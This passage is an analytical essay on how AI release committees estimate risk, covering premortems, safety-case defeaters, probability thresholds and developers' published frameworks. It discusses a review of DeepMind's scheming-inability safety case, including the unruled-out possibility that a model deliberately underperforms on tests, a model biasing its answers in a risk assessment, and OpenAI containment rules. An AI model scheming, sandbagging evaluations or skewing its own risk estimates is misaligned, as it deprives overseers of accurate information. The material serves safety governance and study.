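Barrett and colleagues recommend that after the team's own sessions, coworkers who didn't work on the case challenge it, and then outsiders do the same. They compare the developer to a defense lawyer and the challengers to prosecutors, whose opposite biases should largely cancel out. They also cite a missile defense system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. The comparison works well for finding flaws but less well for estimating probabilities, because an estimate halfway between an optimist's and a pessimist's is accurate only if both are wrong by about the same amount.

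### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. It argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how a team of six used Assurance 2.0 to examine it, each working about one day a week for three months. (Steve Barrett also led the 2025 paper, and Bloomfield is one of the review's authors, so this was not an independent test of the method.)

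DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as good at acting undetected as the most skilled humans and have a basic awareness of its own situation. It adds that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers challenged the first part by looking for disasters that had happened without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example, because the reviewers set the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both cases show that ordinary oversight can let through a single change that does enormous damage, but they were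 accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed.

The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly on the tests. It listed several defeaters itself and said the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

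Parts of the review were failure-framed. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, traced ways it could cause severe harm, and wrote three countercases. For several tasks, they recommend that reviewers make individual assessments before the group discusses them, much as people do in a premortem.

The reviewers graded the evidence on a five-point verbal scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". The stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model wasn't highly stealthy on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack this ability in real use. The awareness tests got the same two grades. The reviewers left numerical estimates out of their main text because the inputs were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. They did not assess overall confidence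 because the case still had unresolved defeaters.

A committee can learn from this review where an argument is weak, but not how likely the harm is. Skilled people who spend four person-months looking for faults in an argument about a new technology will probably find some, whether or not the system is dangerous. The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the document to make a deployment decision or written it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for deployment, but praised DeepMind for stating its argument more explicitly than most developers do.

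### Safety cases written at the end

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In aviation, engineers make the safety case for an engine from the first design onward. Test flights contribute to it, but an engine is safe because of the decisions people made while building it. AI developers tend to write a safety case once a model is finished, and to argue that the model is safe because their tests didn't find a problem.

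This matters for the timing of a premortem. Savannah River's teams hold theirs early, when they can still change the design. If the release committee holds one a week before launch, it may be able to prevent logging from being turned off, but it can't retrain the model. It will then have to accept many of the possible causes of failure on its list, or talk itself out of worrying about them.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. A log of defeaters can become the same kind of exercise. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a confidence measure that counts how many of the identified defeaters the team has resolved. A committee that had resolved ten out of eleven would look thorough, even if the unresolved one was the logging gap. It could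 also raise its score by adding twenty trivial doubts and dismissing them all.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for a company to express its confidence in its main claim as a probability. This could help a team see which doubts matter most, compare two versions of an argument, and know when it has done enough work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that claims using words such as "significantly" are hard to prove wrong, so people who make them have trouble learning from their mistakes.

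Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a body of evidence to a single trustworthy number. Barrett and colleagues also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that some of these methods gave implausible results and that the methods' inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them.

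Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence in the seven-day shutdown claim, which depends on seven components, using made-up probabilities such as 60% for detecting every new attack within a day. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up each component's chance of failure and subtracts the total from 100%, gave zero. To reach 95% by either method, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%, and the shutdown claim was only a small part of a full safety case.

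These methods also penalize thoroughness, because each added claim lowers the total. A premortem that exposed four unstated assumptions would let the committee state its argument more honestly, but it would also lower the confidence score. Bloomfield and Rushby allow analysts to adjust the result by hand to compensate, but that makes the number more subjective.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can capture confidence. They apply probabilities only to arguments they have already judged sound, and mainly to less critical systems. Their later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, proposes a method that accounts for how far the claims depend on one another. This addresses the weakness in simply multiplying probabilities, but people still have to supply the probabilities.

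Confidence in a claim is also different from the risk of an incident. Suppose the committee claims that the risk is 2% and is 95% confident in its argument. The remaining 5% is the chance that the argument is wrong, not the chance of an intrusion. If the argument is wrong, the risk might be 20%, in which case the overall risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. The chance of being wrong therefore adds 0.9 percentage points, which a committee could easily forget to include. So it makes sense to ask "If our argument is wrong, how high could the risk be?" even if nobody trusts the 95% very much.

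### Risk models and the four-part question

A safety case is organized as an argument, while a risk model follows events in the order they would happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025, explains how to build a risk model for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The researchers choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. They then estimate how many such attackers there are, how often each one attempts an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful one does.

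To estimate the chance of success, the researchers start with the harm and work back to the steps it requires. In one scenario, a criminal group holds a small business's data for ransom. The researchers estimated that, without help from AI, the group would have a 50% chance (range 20% to 90%) of running malicious code on the victim's computers and a 70% chance (range 25% to 90%) of then gaining administrator rights. They warned that the source material for both estimates was weak.

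Next, they ask experts how much AI would change each number. An expert might have to suppose that a certain programming task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, then estimate how likely criminals using that model would be to succeed at a given step. The experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). They write down the reasons for their first estimates and focus their discussion on where they disagree most. They then revise their estimates, and the organizers combine them without requiring agreement.

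For each number, the protocol asks four questions in a fixed order. A member of the release committee might answer them like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the lowest plausible value? | 0.5% |
| What is the highest plausible value? | 8% |
| What is your best guess? | 2% |
| How confident are you that the true value is between your lowest and highest? | 70% |

The order of the questions is meant to reduce overconfidence, presumably because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The last question also means that experts don't have to give a 90% range, which people usually make too narrow. This member leaves a 30% chance that the true value is outside the range, and the researchers can allow for that when they turn the answers into a probability distribution.

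Parts of the method are failure-framed, although the four questions are not, because they don't ask anyone to explain a failure or an error. Working back from the harm is the fault-tree form of listing failure modes, and each step requires an estimate of the chance that the attacker succeeds, which is the chance that the defense fails. A committee could hold a premortem between the private estimates and the discussion, so that it has a first estimate made before anyone had imagined the failure.

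### Language models as stand-in experts

One such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop of 22 specialists considered experts in the relevant field the best source of estimates, but that few of those experts also understand AI well enough. Good general forecasters might fill some of the gaps, but nobody knows whether they can judge something as technical as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

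The participants also discussed using language models in place of experts. Some worried that there was too little evidence for the approach, but there was strong interest in finding out whether it works. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, because the models making the estimates are built in much the same way as the systems being assessed. A capable model might recognize that it was part of a risk assessment and bias its answers.

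In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues tried the idea by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play 50 experts with roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasts on the website Metaculus, whose human forecasters may have had more recent information. But its forecasts were also less extreme, and well-calibrated forecasts can still be poor at separating events that happen from those that don't.

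They then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in a cyber safety case were to be true. For seven of them, the answers were between 62% and 73%. Repeating the whole procedure ten times typically changed each answer by 4 to 7 percentage points, so the differences between the seven were little larger than the noise. A team deciding which doubt to investigate first would learn little from them. The low variation shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the answers could still be consistently too high or too low.

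*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* used five simulated cybersecurity experts with more detailed backgrounds. Their estimates closely followed those of one group of human experts but not those of another. Each simulated expert's instructions included the statement "Historically you have been overconfident" and, later, a request to check for both overconfidence and underconfidence. The statement might push a 2% estimate toward the middle of the scale, whether or not 2% is too low. Nobody appears to have tested the statement's effect by itself.

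For now, the release committee would do better to use a language model to suggest defeaters than to estimate probabilities. An engineer can rule out a baseless defeater in about an hour, but the committee may never discover that a probability is wrong. The committee should also avoid relying on the model it is about to release, since any blind spot that makes that model dangerous could also cause it to leave the danger out of its suggestions.

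### The committee's procedure

The committee can combine these methods in six steps. Nobody has tested the full sequence, and the figures below are invented.

The committee starts with an estimate. It writes down exactly what counts as the incident. Each member then answers the four questions alone and lists the routes to an intrusion they already know about. Their best guesses average 2%.

In the premortem, the leader announces that the intrusion has happened, and everyone writes down reasons. The committee ends up with eleven routes, seven of them new. It doesn't re-estimate the risk yet. In the original example, it re-estimated at this point and got 6%, while the imagined intrusion was fresh in everyone's mind and before anyone had checked anything.

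"Security is weak" is too vague to investigate, so the committee rewrites each reason as a defeater, a statement that an engineer could show to be true or false, and attaches it to the claim it threatens. Some defeaters won't fit any claim, which means the safety case has overlooked a route to failure.

**Investigate.** Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with doubts that are likely to be true and cheap to check. Someone other than the author of the claim should do the checking. Four of the results might look like this:

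| Defeater | Claim it threatens | Finding | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can switch off the logs | The monitoring detects any intrusion in time | True | The company locks the logs on |
| A thief with a stolen password can approve dangerous commands | Dangerous commands need a second person's approval | False; approval requires a different account | The committee rejects the defeater and records why |
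| The model gathers permissions it doesn't need | None | Did not happen in 500 test tasks | The company limits permissions and adds a claim about them |
| Attackers combine the model with another company's tool | None | Nobody can test this fully before launch | The committee assesses the risk and decides whether to accept it |

The third result offers only limited reassurance. By the rule of three, 500 tasks without a problem are consistent with a problem rate of up to 0.6% per task, and customers may run thousands of tasks a day.

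Before estimating again, members explain how a year could pass without an incident. They can draw on any safety case claims that survived the investigation. They then answer the same four questions on the same form. Their average best guess is now 4% for the product as it was at the start. The committee might also reasonably have gone below 2% if its first estimate had allowed for stolen passwords and the investigation had ruled that route out.

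The committee records both its original estimate of 2% and its revised estimate of 4%, along with the findings that account for the change. It also records a separate estimate of 2.5% for the product with the logs locked on and permissions limited, because customers will get that version. If the file contained only 2% and 2.5%, a reader would think the exercise had barely mattered, and would miss that the committee had found the product riskier than it believed and then made it safer.

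Keeping both numbers doesn't show which one is more accurate, but the company can use the defeaters to test its members' judgment. Before the investigation, each member could estimate the chance that each defeater is true. With eleven defeaters per release, ten releases would produce 110 predictions per member, most of which the company could score within weeks. But this would only test how well members predict what engineers will find, which is easier than predicting what attackers will do.

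## Using the estimates in decisions to release a model

The release committee needs more than the risk estimates to decide whether to release the model. It also has to consider how much damage the intrusion would do and how much people would gain from the release.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens and *B* the benefit of releasing the model, with *L* and *B* in the same units. On average the release costs *pL* in harm, so it is worthwhile if *pL* is less than *B*. Dividing by *L* gives the threshold, the risk at which the release breaks even:

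p* = B / L

Suppose the intrusion would cost $25 million in total, once the committee adds lawsuits and lost customers to the victims' losses, and the release is worth $1 million. The threshold is then 4%. At a 2% risk, the expected harm is $500,000 and the release comes out $500,000 ahead. At 6%, the expected harm is $1.5 million and it comes out $500,000 behind. The premortem has reversed the decision, although the product is the same and nobody has run a new test. (It is a coincidence of the invented figures that 2% and 6% also get equal Brier scores when the real frequency is 4%.)

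Whoever chooses the question therefore has some control over the decision. A product manager who wants to launch could ask each member only for a probability, while a security lead who wants another month could begin with a premortem, and neither would have to argue about the product. If the threshold were 1% or 10%, the choice of question wouldn't affect the decision, because both estimates would be on the same side of the threshold.

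The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it counts only the $5 million it expects to pay itself, the threshold rises to 20%, and even a 6% risk is well below it. A committee that sets no upper limit on *L* could never release a model, because the threshold would fall to zero.

The committee can often delay the release to fix something, and should then compare the cost of the delay with the risk that the fix removes. Limiting permissions and preventing anyone from turning off the logs lowered the committee's estimate from 4% to 2.5%. With $25 million at stake, that reduction is worth $375,000, so any delay that costs less is worthwhile. The premortem helps here mainly by listing gaps, since nobody can plan a fix for a gap they haven't noticed. But if the premortem also tripled both estimates, the fix would look three times as valuable as it is.

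### Caution in the probability or in the threshold

Some people would favor failure-framed questions because holding back a safe model costs $1 million, while releasing a dangerous one could cost $25 million. A committee that will sometimes be wrong might prefer to err by holding back safe models, and a premortem makes it more likely to err that way.

However, the threshold already includes those costs. Suppose the members think the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is 3%, so the expected harm is $750,000. The benefit is $1 million, so they should release the model even if the 5% makes them uneasy. A member who answers 5% "to be safe" counts the $25 million twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold.

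If the company wants to be more cautious than that, it can do so openly, for example by giving the whole loss double weight. This would raise *L* to $50 million and lower the threshold to 2%. Anyone who reads the decision could see the factor of two and argue about it.

Suppose the committee also uses a premortem that triples its estimates. A release will then pass only if the members would have put its risk below about 0.67% without the premortem. This lowers the effective threshold from 4% to about 0.67%, a factor of six, although the company meant to apply only a factor of two. The 6% will also mislead anyone who later compares it with an estimate made for another product without a premortem.

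A better argument for leaning toward failure framing is that committee members usually work for the company that wants to launch. This is a reason to think their 2% estimate is too low, rather than a reason to fear mistakes. If incidents had happened twice as often as the company's past estimates implied, doubling the next estimate would correct the probability itself. But a company with 40 releases and no incidents can't know how far off its estimates are.

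Cautious members may also be able to express their caution only through their probability estimates, because the company won't write down a threshold. I suspect most people in that position would let their estimates drift upward.

 That is understandable, but it leaves the company with a hidden threshold instead of none.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, puts some of the caution into the decision rule. OpenAI applies "safety margins" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. Outsiders can see this rule and object to it, but they can't tell whether the margins are a factor of two or six, because OpenAI calls them "appropriate" without giving a size.

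### What developers publish

In 2026, the leading developers mostly describe risk in words and capability levels. Anthropic's risk reports use ratings such as "very low" and "low". Comparing these ratings with a 4% threshold requires knowing whether Anthropic would call 4% low.

OpenAI goes a little further and says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These harms include single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so the committee's $10 million intrusion would be far too small to count. But OpenAI relies on tiers that describe what a model can do when it makes decisions. A model in the second of its three cyber tiers might, for example, run a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The tiers give little information about how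 many attackers will try or whether the safeguards will stop them, and OpenAI leaves the overall determination to a "holistic judgment". Under its older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a highly capable model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", which is also not a numerical threshold.

OpenAI made such a judgment in *Path to Astra*, from September 2026. The company had earlier said that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. After more evaluations, it wrote that it believed Astra did reach that level and needed stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to get this designation. Unlike the committee's rise from 2% to 6%, this change followed new tests. But readers can't tell what probability OpenAI meant by "might" or "believe".

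OpenAI also wants more formal arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes some of the rules for the first stage. Training takes place offline, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These rules work the same way whether someone puts the chance of a breach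 at 2% or 6%, which is an advantage when estimates depend so much on wording. Somebody still has to judge whether the rules are strict enough.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also relies on capability levels. Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote its main provisions in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. DeepMind derives the levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and a governance body must judge the safety case adequate before general release. The framework mentions assessing the likelihood of risks "where appropriate". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which evaluates AI models, counts nine developers whose policies use capability thresholds. Two of them, xAI and Magic, put much more emphasis on numerical benchmarks than most, but benchmark scores, like capability levels, aren't probabilities of harm.

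There seems to be no public record of a developer basing a release decision on a premortem. The closest thing is a requirement in OpenAI's May framework that the company write down why it accepts a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. This is a failure-framed question about the argument, much like a request for defeaters, but it doesn't require a probability.

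### Asking the staff

In its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic has used staff surveys to help judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Such surveys make sense because people who work with a model every day notice strengths and weaknesses that tests miss. They are also easy to bias, even unintentionally.

Suppose the committee's company asks 20 engineers, "Could this model break into a well-defended company without a person guiding each step?" Six say yes and 14 say no. The yes answers surprise the managers, who ask those six whether they understood the question. Four change their minds, and the company reports that only two of the 20 believe the model can do it.

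Each of the four may have had a good reason to change their answer, but some of the 14 may have misread the question too. If the managers had gone back to everyone and three of the 14 had switched to yes, the result would have been five out of 20. Questioning only one side can move the total in only one direction, however fair each conversation is. This reverses the premortem's bias, because only the people who expect trouble have to consider that they might be wrong.

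The wording also matters, because "Could this model" might refer to what the model can do today or after three months of work on better tools. If the company clarifies this only for people who said yes, it has asked the two groups different questions.

Twenty engineers is also a small sample. Even if all 20 had said no, up to about 14% of similar engineers might have said yes (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and that assumes the company chose the 20 at random. The share who say yes isn't the probability that the model has the ability. If the two engineers who still say yes are the only ones who have tried the model on a real network, their answers may be more informative than the other 18 engineers' answers.

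A company that uses such a survey should publish the exact question, how it chose the respondents, the answers before and after any follow-up, and who received one. Letting people answer anonymously would also help, since employees know which answer would delay the launch.

### The demand for numbers

Collman and colleagues object to judging risk without probabilities in a 2025 essay, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which authors give their own views. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None gave the threshold in the decision rule, which is the level of remaining risk the company would accept, and none provided for assigning any probabilities, so *p* was missing too.

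Collman and colleagues begin with something close to a premortem. A developer can gather the smartest people it knows, have them tell compelling stories about what could go wrong, and then watch for early signs of each. But the list will be incomplete, and tests may miss even the dangers on the list. A company that deals only with the risks it has identified is assuming that the rest are small. Collman and colleagues consider that assumption unreasonable, especially for systems where nobody can put a limit on how bad the outcomes could be.

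They illustrate this by inserting words that the companies left out, such as "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its models. They also point out that Anthropic promised a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking any substantial threat, yet left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the subject well enough. They argue that a company that understands a risk poorly should give a wide estimate of it rather than leave it out.

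They want companies to ask how likely they are to fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, fail to detect one, or fail to find an adequate safeguard. These questions are failure-framed, but they concern the company's own process rather than a single release. The release committee could use them to check its 2% estimate. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that its tests missed a dangerous capability, and a 2% risk of the incident if they didn't. The overall risk then reaches the 4% threshold if the risk given a missed capability is at least 22%. Members may find it easier to judge whether 22% is plausible than to estimate the overall risk directly.

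One objection is that critics would dispute any numbers the companies published. Collman and colleagues reply that allowing such disputes is largely why companies should publish, because people can't correct an estimate they can't see. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop.

Developers have since met some of these criticisms, though not necessarily in response to the essay. Collman and colleagues had complained that companies treated test results as an upper bound on what a model can do. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. Collman and colleagues had said this comparison was missing, but they had asked for it in numbers, and Anthropic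 gave its overall ratings in words.

A stronger reply is that a number can make weak evidence look solid. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case left numerical estimates out of their main text partly because the real disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing, which an estimate such as "3%" would not have shown.

Collman and colleagues make the stronger argument, since a company can publish both the number and the disagreement, while "low" hides both. But anyone who demands the number should also demand the question used to get it. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates suggests that a new answer form and a few examples can shrink an estimate enormously, so a company free to choose its form could get below almost any threshold without lying.

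### When a premortem becomes a formality

A company could also require a premortem and get very little from it. *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, a 2019 paper by Klein, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, is about the misuse of premortems on Wall Street. Sonkin and Johnson are former investors and professors of finance (Capital Allocators, 2019). Gandhi (2021) lists the paper as an unpublished manuscript at Columbia University. The complaint is plausible, but Klein invented the method, so it isn't independent evidence of how common the misuse is.

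In *The Pre-Mortem*, Klein (2003) has the team list reasons the plan could fail, revise the plan, and review the list every few months. An investment firm could do a premortem in name only. The analyst who proposed a purchase might fill in a box marked "premortem" with a recession, higher interest rates and new competitors, which are risks for almost any company, and nobody would look at the box again.

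AI developers would have a further reason to let the exercise weaken. If everyone knows that a premortem tends to raise the estimate and that the threshold is 4%, people who want to launch will prefer a short meeting with a mild question, even if they are honest. A leader under pressure might say "let's think about what could go wrong" instead of telling people to assume a failure has happened, and give them three minutes to write instead of 20. The committee would still record the meeting as a premortem.

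### Settling the question before anyone answers

The simplest protection is to fix the procedure before anyone knows the result. The company writes down the exact questions, the answer form, the time allowed for each step and the threshold, preferably months before a launch decision. People who don't answer the questions should set the threshold. Otherwise a member who wants to release the model can see an estimate of 6% and then argue that the benefit is $2 million, which would raise the threshold to 8%.

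The company should also give different wordings to different people, because nobody can answer a neutral question as if they had never done a premortem. It could divide 12 qualified people at random into two groups and have everyone give a first estimate. One group would then hold a premortem while the other spent the same time on an ordinary discussion of the release, and both would estimate again. If both groups' estimates rise from 2% to 6%, the discussion probably matters more than the imagined failure. Random assignment is important because the most worried engineers might otherwise all choose the premortem.

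With six people in each group, one unusual member could account for the whole difference. The company would need to repeat the comparison over many releases to learn how much its premortems usually raise an estimate. For a single release, the second group is mainly useful for showing the committee when its decision depends on how the question is worded.

The company should decide in advance what to do in that case. If both groups end up below 4%, it can release the model, and if both end up above, it should wait. If one group says 2% and the other 6%, the average is exactly 4%, which favors neither choice, so the committee would do better to look for more evidence. Suppose it considers 2% and 6% equally likely to be right. Releasing the model would then gain nothing on average, the same as holding it back. If an investigation could show which figure was right, the committee would release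 the model at 2% and gain $500,000, or hold it back at 6% and lose nothing. The investigation is therefore worth up to $250,000, which would pay for a lot of testing on whether customers can switch off the logs.

Finally, the company should publish the first estimates with the later ones, along with the wording, the number of people in each group and the threshold. Readers who see only the later estimate of 6% can't tell whether the committee found a serious flaw or was only frightened by the exercise, and the first estimate of 2% alone wouldn't show them that a premortem took place.

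A published list of untested routes to an intrusion would help attackers, so the company should withhold those details. Its lawyers may also worry about how a published estimate of 6% would look in court after an incident. For companies that won't publish their numbers, Collman and colleagues suggest a fallback of sharing them in closed sessions with auditors and regulators who can spot inadequacies and have the power to halt the work.
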